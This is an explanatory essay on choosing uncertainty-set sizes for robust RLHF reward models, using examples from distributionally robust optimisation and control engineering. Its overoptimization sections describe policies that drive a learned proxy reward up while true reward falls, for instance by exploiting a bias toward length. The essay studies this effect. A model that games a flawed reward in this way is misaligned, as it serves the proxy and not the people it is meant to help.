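# How big should the uncertainty set be when making learned reward models robust?

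## What does it mean to put an uncertainty set around a learned reward?

An uncertainty set is a collection of models that a designer treats as possible because the best single estimate may be wrong. Statisticians, economists and control engineers (who design feedback systems such as autopilots) use such sets to find a decision that performs acceptably under every model in the set, even if another decision would do better if the estimate were exactly right. Researchers have recently tried the same idea on language models, where the uncertain estimate is a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. The designer has to choose the size of the set, and that choice strongly affects the result.

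### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though they cannot write down what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, but it is still the main method for training style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

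The link between preferences and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and takes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the model predicts that people prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time and A to C 69 per cent of the time. As Lambert points out, these predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to all three rewards changes none of them. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, but they do have a unit, since one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by $e$, about 2.7.

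Developers commonly build a reward model by attaching a small layer that outputs one number to a language model. They train it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The resulting score $\hat r$ is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what people would prefer on reflection, which nobody observes directly.

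The last step is to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule $\pi$ that assigns probabilities to responses. In the standard form given by Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, training solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

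Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before reward training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, defined below, measures how far the new policy has drifted from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, then $\beta = 0.5$ leads to about 53, 36 and 11 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, A gets about 88 per cent, B gets 12 and C gets almost nothing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the penalty is there to keep the policy close to the training distribution. The scores are less trustworthy far from that distribution.

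### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when a policy drifts too far. Human labels are too expensive for the thousands of measurements this requires, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model, trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. *Overoptimization* is this pattern of a rising proxy reward and a falling true reward.

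The curves have a simple shape. Write $s$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where one draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the gold reward follows

$$R(s) = s\,(a - b\,s),$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the reward model. The gold reward therefore peaks at $s = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the fit is $R(s) = s\,(a - b \log s)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict a run with $n$ up to 60,000.

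Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the gold reward falls, rather than levelling off, because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality is weaker. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. Independent noise in the proxy can also make the policy's true reward lower than the proxy indicates, because selecting hard for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. But Gao and colleagues prove that if the true reward is normally distributed and the noise is normal or tightly bounded, the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does. A fall therefore requires noise outside these cases or some other kind of error.

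They also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted from its starting point. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward by limiting drift, but it doesn't increase the gold reward for a given amount of drift.

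How much drift a reward model can tolerate depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. The measured peaks fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though plain $\log M$ fits almost as well for their smallest proxy model. The gain grows slowly under either fit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent. They advise letting the KL budget grow with $\log M$.

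In all these experiments the gold model stands in for people, so they measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels. They miss that labels can also depart from what people want, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

### The max-min problem

Overoptimization has older relatives. Anyone who optimises against an estimate tends to pick the options that the estimate flatters, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list several names for the effect, among them "the optimizer's curse" and, in machine learning, overfitting. The remedy that they survey is to stop trusting a single estimate. For a learned reward it looks like this:

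$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad \mathcal{U}_\rho = \{\, r : D(r, \hat r) \le \rho \,\}.$$

In words: for each policy, find the reward in the set $\mathcal{U}_\rho$ under which that policy does worst, and then choose the policy whose worst case is best. It is convenient to imagine an adversary who sees the policy and picks the reward. A policy that solves this problem is *value-robust*. (A *regret-robust* policy instead minimises its worst shortfall from the best policy for the same reward.)

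Defining the uncertainty set requires choosing a centre, a distance and a radius. The centre $\hat r$ is the nominal model, the best single estimate of the reward. The distance $D$ determines which errors count as small, and the radius $\rho$, or budget, determines how much error to allow for. At $\rho = 0$ the set contains only the proxy reward $\hat r$, and the problem is ordinary reward maximisation. As $\rho$ grows, the set includes less and less plausible rewards, and the policy has to guard against all of them.

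An uncertainty set can also contain probability distributions instead of rewards. Xu and colleagues put theirs around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels that generated the preference data, and minimise the worst-case training loss over the set. Optimisation papers often call a set of distributions like this an "ambiguity set".

### Four distances

Four ways of measuring the distance from a nominal distribution $\hat P$ to another distribution $P$ recur in this literature.

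- The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of turning $\hat P$ into $P$ by moving probability about: $W(P,\hat P) = \min_\gamma \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}[c(z,z')]$, where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving the mass and $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving it from $z$ to $z'$. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picturing one pile of sand reshaped into another, where both the amount of sand and the length of the haul add to the work.
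- The KL divergence is $\sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}$. It asks how much likelier $P$ makes the outcomes that it typically produces, on a logarithmic scale.
- The chi-squared divergence is $\sum_z \hat P(z) \big(\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)} - 1\big)^2$. Because of the square, a few outcomes that $P$ makes vastly more likely weigh much more heavily than they do in the KL divergence.
- The total variation distance is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_z \lvert P(z) - \hat P(z)\rvert$. It is the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any event.

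A *Wasserstein ball* is the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. The other three measures give *divergence balls*.

A radius can be interpreted only if one knows which distance it refers to. Suppose people prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time under the nominal distribution and 45 per cent of the time under the alternative. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.10, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.04 and the KL divergence is about 0.02. The Wasserstein distance is 0.10 times the distance the designer assigns between the two labels.

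Wasserstein and KL balls also differ in which distributions they can contain. If $\hat P$ puts all its mass on one point and $P$ puts all its mass on another, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points, while the KL divergence is infinite, however close the points are. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that a KL ball of any finite radius therefore excludes every distribution that gives probability to something the nominal distribution rules out. The same is true of chi-squared as defined above. A KL ball around a record of past comparisons therefore contains only reweightings of that record. This is a problem because overoptimization seems to come largely from responses unlike the recorded ones. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give probability to comparisons nobody made, as long as the cost function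 places them near recorded ones. The difficulty is then choosing the cost function, because the designer has to decide when two pieces of text are close.

### Three responses and a budget

The three responses from earlier have proxy rewards of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. If the radius is $d$, the adversary may lower these rewards by a total of $d$, split among them in any way.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward. They measure the distance between two sets of scores by adding up the absolute differences over all responses to a prompt. They show that the ball then reduces to a budget, because the average rewards it allows are exactly those whose total absolute difference from the learned reward is at most $d$. An adversary trying to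 hurt the policy could also raise rewards, but would gain nothing by doing so.

Lowering a response's reward by one point costs the policy that response's probability. So the adversary spends everything on the likeliest response, and the value-robust policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - d \cdot \max_y \pi(y).$$

The policy gives up some proxy reward to avoid relying too heavily on any one response. Only three policies matter, and the table gives their worst-case rewards.

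| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Worst case, $d=0.1$ | Worst case, $d=0.5$ | Worst case, $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | **0.90** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| A and B equally | 0.90 | 0.85 | **0.65** | −0.10 |
| A, B and C equally | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | **0.00** |

With a budget of 0.1, the policy picks only A, as it would with no adversary. At 0.5 it splits evenly between A and B, and at 2 it spreads over all three, including C, which the reward model rates poorly. The policy switches at $d = 0.2$ and $d = 1.4$. A leads B by 0.2, so with a larger budget the adversary can push A below B. Lowering both A and B to the level of C takes 0.8 plus 0.6, or 1.4. Because the policy changes only at these two values, budgets of 0.3 and 1.3 give the same policy, even though 0.1 and 0.3 give different ones.

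The value of hedging depends on how wrong the scores are. If they are right, the even split at $d = 0.5$ loses 0.1 of reward and the three-way split at $d = 2$ loses a third. Suppose instead that A scored well only because it is long, and that people on reflection would rate it 0.3. Then A alone earns 0.3, the even split 0.55 and the three-way split 0.43. The even split does best, even though an error of 0.7 lies outside the $d = 0.5$ set that produced it.

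The comparisons give only partial guidance on how large $d$ should be. If labellers have compared A with B a hundred times and preferred A in 55 cases, the standard error on the reward gap is about 0.2, which is where the policy first switches. Ten thousand comparisons would reduce it to 0.02. But no number of comparisons would reveal a preference for longer responses that the labellers share, and there may be no useful comparisons for a response unlike any they have seen.

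## How do control engineers measure how wrong their model may be?

Control engineers usually describe a model's error with a curve instead of a single number. The curve shows the largest error they expect at each frequency, because a typical model of a machine is good for slow movements and poor for fast ones. The budget $d$ in the three-response example allowed the same error in the score of A as in the score of C, whereas an engineer would first ask which score was more likely to be wrong.

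### Plants, feedback and frequency response

The *plant* is the thing an engineer wants to control, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, and the *controller* is the rule that chooses its input. In a *feedback* loop, the controller adjusts the input to reduce the difference between the plant's measured output and the desired value. This corrects many errors even when nobody knows their cause. But feedback can also make things worse. If a shower takes a few seconds to respond, someone who keeps turning up the heat while the water is cold will soon find it far too hot, and may then keep swinging between too hot and too cold.

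Engineers often describe a plant by how it responds to a sine wave. If the plant is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency but with a different size and a lag. The *frequency response* $G(j\omega)$ is a complex number for each frequency $\omega$. Its magnitude is the ratio of output size to input size, and its angle gives the lag. The frequency $\omega$ is in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s.

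Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in the standard textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, explain that model error can make a stable linear loop unstable, because its effect depends on the input, and feedback makes the input depend on the output. Model error therefore can't be treated as extra independent noise in the output, which never destabilizes such a loop, however large it is. Similarly, well-behaved independent noise in a reward model cannot by itself explain overoptimization.

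### Building an uncertainty weight

The usual way to write the uncertainty set is

$$G_p(j\omega) = G(j\omega)\,\big(1 + w(j\omega)\,\Delta(j\omega)\big), \qquad |\Delta(j\omega)| \le 1 \ \text{ for all } \omega.$$

$G$ is the nominal model and $G_p$ is any plant that the design must allow for. $\Delta$ can be any stable system whose gain never exceeds 1, and the *uncertainty weight* $w$ sets the scale of the error. At a frequency where $|w| = 0.2$, the real response may differ from the nominal response by up to 20 per cent of the nominal size. The difference can be in any direction in the complex plane, so it may affect the size of the output, its timing or both. Engineers call this *multiplicative uncertainty*. The weight serves as the radius, but it has a separate value at every frequency.

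Skogestad and Postlethwaite build the weight as follows.

1. Choose a nominal model $G$. It may be simpler than the best model available.
2. Collect plausible plants, for example by simulating the model with its parameters at different values.
3. At each frequency, compute the relative error of every plant and keep the largest: $\ell(\omega) = \max_{G_p} \left| \frac{G_p(j\omega) - G(j\omega)}{G(j\omega)} \right|$.
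4. Find a simple function $w$ with $|w(j\omega)| \ge \ell(\omega)$ at every frequency.

In one of their examples, a plant has a gain, a delay and a time constant (a measure of how sluggish it is), each between 2 and 3. Trying three values of each gives 27 plants. The largest relative error is 0.2 at low frequencies and 2.5 at high ones. Their first simple curve falls slightly below the largest error near 1 rad/s, so they multiply it by a correction that raises it there. They also warn that the worst plant may not be among the 27, because it may lie between the values tried.

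The finished set usually contains many plants that nobody simulated. In an exercise from the same book, the nominal model is $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for $j\omega$, and the weight allows an error of 25 per cent at low frequencies, 100 per cent at 8 rad/s and 400 per cent at very high frequencies. The set includes plants with an extra delay of up to 0.13 seconds, plants with 13 additional small lags, and plants with a lightly damped vibration at 70 rad/s. A designer who had thought only of the delay would also have allowed for the vibration. Skogestad and Postlethwaite regard such unmodelled behaviour as the most important reason for describing uncertainty by frequency. Every model omits some of this behaviour, and they say its relative error always exceeds 100 per cent at some frequency.

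### Uncertain gain and an unmodelled delay

Suppose a plant's gain may be up to 20 per cent above or below its nominal value, and its response may be up to 0.1 seconds late. The nominal model has the average gain and no delay. In *Uncertainty weight selection for H-infinity and mu-control methods*, Lundstrom, Skogestad and Wang (1991) looked for the smallest set at each frequency that covers all the plants in a range like this.

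A delay of $\theta$ leaves the size of a sine wave alone and turns its angle by $\theta\omega$. The worst plant has the highest gain, $1+r$ times the nominal one, and the longest delay that matters at that frequency. Its relative error is $|(1+r)e^{-j\theta\omega} - 1|$, which works out as

$$\ell(\omega) = \sqrt{r^2 + 2(1+r)\big(1 - \cos \theta\omega\big)} \quad \text{for } \omega < \pi/\theta,$$

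and stays at $2 + r$ for higher frequencies. The table gives its values for $r = 0.2$.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Largest relative error, delay up to 0.1 s | Largest relative error, delay up to 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 1.85 | 2.20 |

At very low frequencies only the uncertain gain matters, and the error is 0.2. With a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, the error passes 1 at about 9.3 rad/s. From that frequency up, the disc of possible responses includes zero, so the set contains a plant that does not respond at all. Above it, the set also contains plants that respond in the opposite direction to the nominal model. No controller can tightly control all of these plants, so the usable *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies over which the loop controls the plant well, is limited to about 9.3 rad/s. This limit follows from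 how the designer described the uncertainty and applies to any controller they then choose.

Doubling the assumed delay halves the cap to about 4.6 rad/s, because delay and frequency enter the formula only as a product. Uncertainty in the gain matters much less. Doubling it to 40 per cent lowers the cap only to about 8.0 rad/s, and eliminating it would raise the cap only to 10.5 rad/s. So an engineer who wants a faster loop should measure the delay. A single radius for the whole model would not show which of the two matters more.

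Skogestad and Postlethwaite also give a simple weight for such cases, here $w(s) = (0.11s + 0.2)/(0.05s + 1)$. It crosses 1 at 10 rad/s rather than 9.3, so it leaves out a few of the plants. They give a more complicated weight that covers them all, but suggest starting with the simple one in practice.

Enlarging an uncertainty set reduces performance only if the added cases change the decision. The nominal model above has no delay. A model with the average delay would be nearer the middle of the plausible plants and need a smaller set, but Skogestad and Postlethwaite cite a study of a similar plant in which the delay-free model gave the best controllers, even though it needed by far the largest set. The worst plants were those with the longest lag, which the smaller sets also contained, and most of the extra plants in the largest set were easier to control. Likewise, in the three-response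 example, budgets of 0.3 and 1.3 led to the same policy.

### Structured and unstructured uncertainty

The gain-and-delay example starts from *structured* uncertainty, where the engineer knows the form of the model but not the exact values of some of its numbers. Replacing the pairs of gain and delay with a disc of possible responses makes the uncertainty easier to work with. It also loses some of the structure, because the disc includes plants that no gain and delay in the original ranges would produce.

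The difference matters more when a plant has several inputs and outputs. The error is then a matrix. If each input has its own valve or motor, and their errors are independent, the error matrix has entries only on its diagonal. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2023) defines unstructured uncertainty as the use of a full matrix, restricted only in its overall size. A full matrix also allows an error in one motor to affect another motor's channel.

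Skogestad and Postlethwaite calculate how much the worst case grows when the uncertainty set ignores the structure of the errors. Their plant has two inputs and two outputs, and the second input moves the first output a hundred times as much as it moves the second. The controller inverts the model, and both calculations allow an error of 20 per cent. With independent errors in the two inputs, the loop amplifies a disturbance by a factor of up to 20.4, which is already bad enough that the design needs changing. A full error matrix also allows each input to disturb the other, which would not happen with two separate motors, and this makes the worst case fifty times larger, at 1,022. The reward budget $d$ is unstructured in the same sense, because the adversary may lower any score, whether or not any known bias of labellers would produce that error.

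Small errors can also be more serious than they look. In another of their examples, a model of a two-input plant has gains of 87, −88, 109 and −108, while the true values are 87.8, −86.4, 108.2 and −109.6. Every entry is within 2 per cent, but the determinant of the gain matrix has the wrong sign, so some combination of inputs pushes the plant in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Any controller that uses this model and keeps correcting until the steady error is gone will make the real plant unstable. Measuring the error entry by entry therefore does little to reveal this problem. It can also allow for combinations of errors that are physically unrealistic, because the same physical process often determines several entries at once, so their errors are not independent.

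### Bounds from measured residuals

*Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* (Waszak and Andrisani, 1999) observes that most work on robust control takes the bound on model error as given. When engineers don't know the plausible parameter ranges, they have to get the bound from experiments.

Fitting a model to recorded inputs and outputs is called *system identification*. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) describes a simple version in which engineers inject a random input, record the plant's response and fit the nominal model by least squares. An experiment reveals only the behaviours that the input excites, so slow inputs would reveal almost nothing about the 0.1-second delay.

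*Residuals* are the differences between the measured outputs and those the model predicts. Lennart Ljung, a specialist in system identification, proposed fitting a second model to them. Any part of the residuals that this second model can predict from the input is an error of the first model. The thesis *Quality Estimation of Approximate Models* calls this *model error modelling*. When the error model is linear, its preferred way to show the result is by frequency, which lets an engineer read off roughly how large the uncertainty weight should be. The method assumes little about the plant, but it does assume that future residuals will behave like past ones.

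Part of each residual comes from noise, and engineers can't always tell how much from a single record. Repeating the same input helps them separate noise from model error, because the model error recurs in every run while outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, vary between runs.

### Model invalidation

Once engineers have an uncertainty set, they can test it against recorded data. *Model Invalidation* (Smith and Doyle, 1989) posed the problem for robust control, and *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) developed the test. Given a limit on the energy of the noise and one recorded input and output, the test checks whether some plant in the set, together with some noise within the limit, would have produced exactly that record. If none would, the set and the noise limit cannot both be right.

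For example, the set with a 20 per cent gain error and a 0.1-second delay allows a relative error of 0.23 at 1 rad/s. Suppose an engineer feeds in a sine wave at that frequency and measures an output 35 per cent larger than the nominal model predicts. The set accounts for at most 23 points of that, so at least 12 must come from noise. If the engineer knows that noise contributes no more than 5 points, the set is too small.

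Smith and Doyle do the same for a whole record. At each frequency, they keep the model error within its permitted size and find the least noise that would explain the data. They then add up the energy of that noise over all frequencies, and if the total exceeds the limit, the data refute the model. A total within the limit is much weaker evidence for the model, partly because the errors found at separate frequencies may not fit together into one physical system, which can respond only to past inputs.

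Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation*, developed a test that uses the recorded signals moment by moment instead of frequency by frequency, but it covers a narrower class of model errors. Dorobantu et al. (2013), in *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models*, note that the rigorous tests based on optimisation apply only to simple models, while statistical methods apply widely but usually lack definite guarantees. Their method combines a statistical measure of fit with standard robust-control metrics to decide whether an uncertain aircraft model can represent a recorded flight.

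Invalidation can refute a set but never confirm it. Smith and Doyle call the term "model validation" misleading because a future experiment may refute a model that has passed every test so far. If a set survives, every larger set survives too, so the data can show that a radius is too small but not that it is too large. The noise limit is another weakness. Smith and Doyle point out that one can attribute the residuals entirely to noise or entirely to model error, and an engineer who allows enough noise can keep almost any set from being refuted. In practice, engineers run many experiments to separate noise from model error.

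Smith and Doyle also suggest running the test continuously once the plant is in operation. If the model error needed to explain the data grows slowly, the equipment may be wearing out. A sudden jump suggests that something has broken.

### Sets that contain the plant with a stated probability

In more recent methods, engineers choose the size of the set by calculating how likely it is to contain the true plant. In *coarse-ID control* (ID for identification), they fit a rough linear model to a limited number of experiments, calculate a bound on its error that holds with high probability, and design a single controller to work for every system within the bound. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about four times as many experiments.

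Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, apply this idea to plants that engineers already partly understand. They keep the known physics in the nominal model and separate out the unknown part, in their example a curve relating one signal to another. They measure points on the curve and fit it with Gaussian process regression, a method that estimates both the curve and how uncertain it is at each point. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true curve $\phi$ satisfies

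$$|\phi(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated curve and $\sigma$ is its estimated uncertainty, which is small near measured points and large far from them. They then find the steepest and shallowest straight lines that enclose the band, and design a controller for every curve between those lines. With more data the band narrows and the controller performs better.

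The formula for $\beta$ includes an upper limit on how irregular the true curve can be, which the engineer must supply in advance. If this limit is too low, the stated probability is no longer guaranteed. Fiedler and colleagues say that earlier researchers found such bounds hard to apply and chose the size of the set by rule of thumb, which gives up the guarantee.

*Conformal prediction* avoids assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, consider engineers who have built and tested many designs, such as wings of different shapes, and want a controller for a new one. From the test records, the engineers estimate each design's dynamics, meaning the matrices that determine how it moves and responds to inputs. They use some of the designs to train a predictor of the dynamics and hold back the rest for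 calibration. The uncertainty set is a ball around the predicted dynamics of the new design, and the prediction errors on the held-back designs set its radius. With 99 held-back designs and a target of 90 per cent, the radius is the 90th smallest error. The ball then contains the new design's dynamics with probability at least 90 per cent.

That guarantee requires the new design to be *exchangeable* with the calibration designs, meaning that it must look like another draw from the same population. The probability is also an average over such designs, and the set may miss the true dynamics much more often for an unusual one. Engineers can only estimate the true dynamics of the calibration designs from test records, a complication that Patel and colleagues treat separately. Even when the set contains the true dynamics, their limit on the performance lost to caution grows with the size of the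 set, so demanding a higher probability can sacrifice more performance. They report better results on several engineering systems than with two standard ways of making a controller robust.

### What engineers can rely on

All these methods depend on experiments that measure the quantity of interest. An engineer who wants to hold a temperature steady can measure it as often as necessary. A developer training a reward model can ask several people about the same pair of answers, which separates random disagreement from a consistent preference. But repetition doesn't expose a bias that the labellers share, and if they share one, invalidation would test the reward model against wrong labels.

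Engineers also know some of the physics before they collect any data. For example, they know that a delay shifts the phase of a sine wave in proportion to its frequency, and they often know that one motor's error does not depend on another's. This lets them extend an uncertainty weight to frequencies where they have few measurements, and leave out errors that could not occur. The nearest equivalent for reward models is the set of curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold reward as the policy drifted. Those curves describe particular experiments, and there is no theory as firm as the physics of a delay for predicting how they would change with a new model or a new group of labellers.

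Finally, an engineer usually knows the range of conditions in which the plant will operate, and can restrict it if necessary. *Controllers for Amplitude Limited Model Error Models* (Glad, Helmersson and colleagues, 2005) points out that an error model typically holds only for inputs up to a certain size, so it is natural to keep the controller's inputs within that limit. Similarly, the KL penalty keeps a policy near the reference policy. But reward training works by changing which responses the policy gives, so the error measured on the old responses may be a poor guide to the error on the new ones.

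## How do control engineers decide how much performance to give up?

Control engineers calculate the performance a feedback loop can guarantee for every plant in the uncertainty set, and compare it with what they need. If the guarantee is too weak, they can redesign the controller, relax the specification, or shrink the set by measuring the plant better. For a plant with one input and one output, they can calculate the guarantee from just the uncertainty weight and two properties of the loop.

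### Sensitivity and complementary sensitivity

Suppose the nominal plant has frequency response $G$ and the controller has frequency response $K$. Their product $L = GK$ is the *loop gain*. A disturbance $d$, such as a gust of wind, adds to the output $y$, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the output, so $y = d - Ly$. Solving for $y$ gives $y = Sd$, where

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad S + T = 1.$$

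The *sensitivity* $S$ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback. The *complementary sensitivity* $T$ is the fraction of the sensor noise that reaches the output. If $L = 9$ at some frequency, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance but passes on nine tenths of the noise. Because $S$ and $T$ add to one, no controller can make both small at the same frequency.

### Robust stability and robust performance

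$T$ also determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. Replace $G$ with another plant from the set, $G(1 + w\Delta)$, where $w$ is the uncertainty weight and $|\Delta| \le 1$. Then

$$1 + L(1 + w\Delta) = (1+L)(1 + wT\Delta).$$

A loop that is stable with the nominal plant can become unstable with another plant in the set only if this expression reaches zero at some frequency. The condition for *robust stability* is therefore $|wT| < 1$ at every frequency. For example, $|T|$ must stay below one half at frequencies where the model may be wrong by 200 per cent.

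For performance, the engineer chooses the largest acceptable sensitivity at each frequency and writes it as $1/|w_P|$. Model error changes the sensitivity from $S$ to $S/(1+wT\Delta)$, and the worst plant in the set brings its size to $|S|/(1-|wT|)$. Keeping this below $1/|w_P|$ gives the condition for *robust performance*:

$$|w_P S| + |wT| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency}.$$

The plant from the previous section has a gain uncertain by 20 per cent and a delay of up to 0.1 seconds. Suppose a controller for it achieves $S = 0.1$ and $T = 0.9$ with the nominal model at each frequency in the table.

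| Frequency (rad/s) | Largest relative error | Fraction of disturbance left, nominal plant | Fraction left, worst plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.85 | 0.10 | unstable |

At 1 rad/s the model error hardly matters. At 10 rad/s the same controller could make the disturbance almost three times as large, and no other controller could guarantee to reduce it. The same limit applies at any frequency where the model error can be 100 per cent or more ($|w| \ge 1$). Since $S + T = 1$, $|S|$ is at least $1 - |T|$, which at these frequencies is at least $1 - |wT|$, so the worst-case sensitivity is at least 1. The best guarantee comes from setting $T = 0$, which leaves the disturbance unchanged.

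### The structured singular value

When a plant has several inputs and outputs, or several separate sources of error, the simple sum no longer works. Engineers use the *structured singular value*, written $\mu$, instead. They collect all the uncertain parts into one matrix $\Delta$ and everything else, including the controller, into another matrix $M$. Balas and Doyle (1990), in *Robustness and Performance Tradeoffs in Control Design for Flexible Structures*, define it as

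$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \text{ has the permitted structure and } \det(I + M\Delta) = 0\}}.$$

Here $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$ is the size of the error, defined as the most it can amplify a signal. The loop is on the edge of instability when the determinant is zero, so the smallest permitted error that would destabilise it has size $1/\mu$. If no permitted error would destabilise the loop, $\mu$ is zero. Engineers scale the errors so that the set contains those of size up to 1. The loop is then stable for the whole set if $\mu$ is below 1 at every frequency.

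The structure of the errors affects how much error the loop can tolerate. Suppose $M$ has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries of 100 and 0.01. If the two errors are independent, $\Delta$ is diagonal and the determinant is $1 - \delta_1\delta_2$, because 100 times 0.01 is 1. Destabilising the loop then takes errors of size 1, so $\mu = 1$. If $\Delta$ may be any matrix, a single cross-coupling error of 0.01 is enough. An engineer who ignored the structure would therefore underestimate the tolerable error by a factor of 100.

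Engineers can use the same number to test performance. They add a fictitious error, sized by the specification, that feeds the remaining disturbance back into the loop. The original loop meets its specification for every plant in the set exactly when the enlarged loop passes the stability test. With one input and one output, $\mu$ for the enlarged loop is $|w_P S| + |wT|$. If $\mu$ is 2, the controller achieves half the specified performance for half the specified uncertainty.

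Computing $\mu$ exactly is hard, so engineers usually calculate an upper bound by rescaling the signals in the loop. In the example above, rescaling turns the entries 100 and 0.01 into two ones and makes the bound exact. To design a controller, engineers alternate between finding the best scaling for the current controller and the best controller for the current scaling. Balas and Doyle point out that this procedure works well in practice but may not find the best controller overall.

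### Fixing the set or fixing the performance

Engineers can use these tests to answer two questions, both stated in Li's *On Quantifying Tolerable Closed-Loop Uncertainty in Frequency Domain*. The first is how much performance a controller can guarantee for a fixed uncertainty set. The second is how large an uncertainty set the loop can tolerate when the controller and the required performance are fixed.

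In *Stability- and performance-robustness tradeoffs*, Vasconcelos, Athans and colleagues (2008) simulated three carts joined by springs and dampers, and designed controllers to hold two of the carts still. Their measure of guaranteed performance was 223 when they knew the stiffness of one spring almost exactly. It fell to 135 when the stiffness could be 25 per cent higher or lower, to 64 at 50 per cent, and to 23 at 75 per cent. When random forces disturbed the carts, the middle cart's typical displacement changed much less than the guarantee, only roughly doubling from the smallest uncertainty set to the largest.

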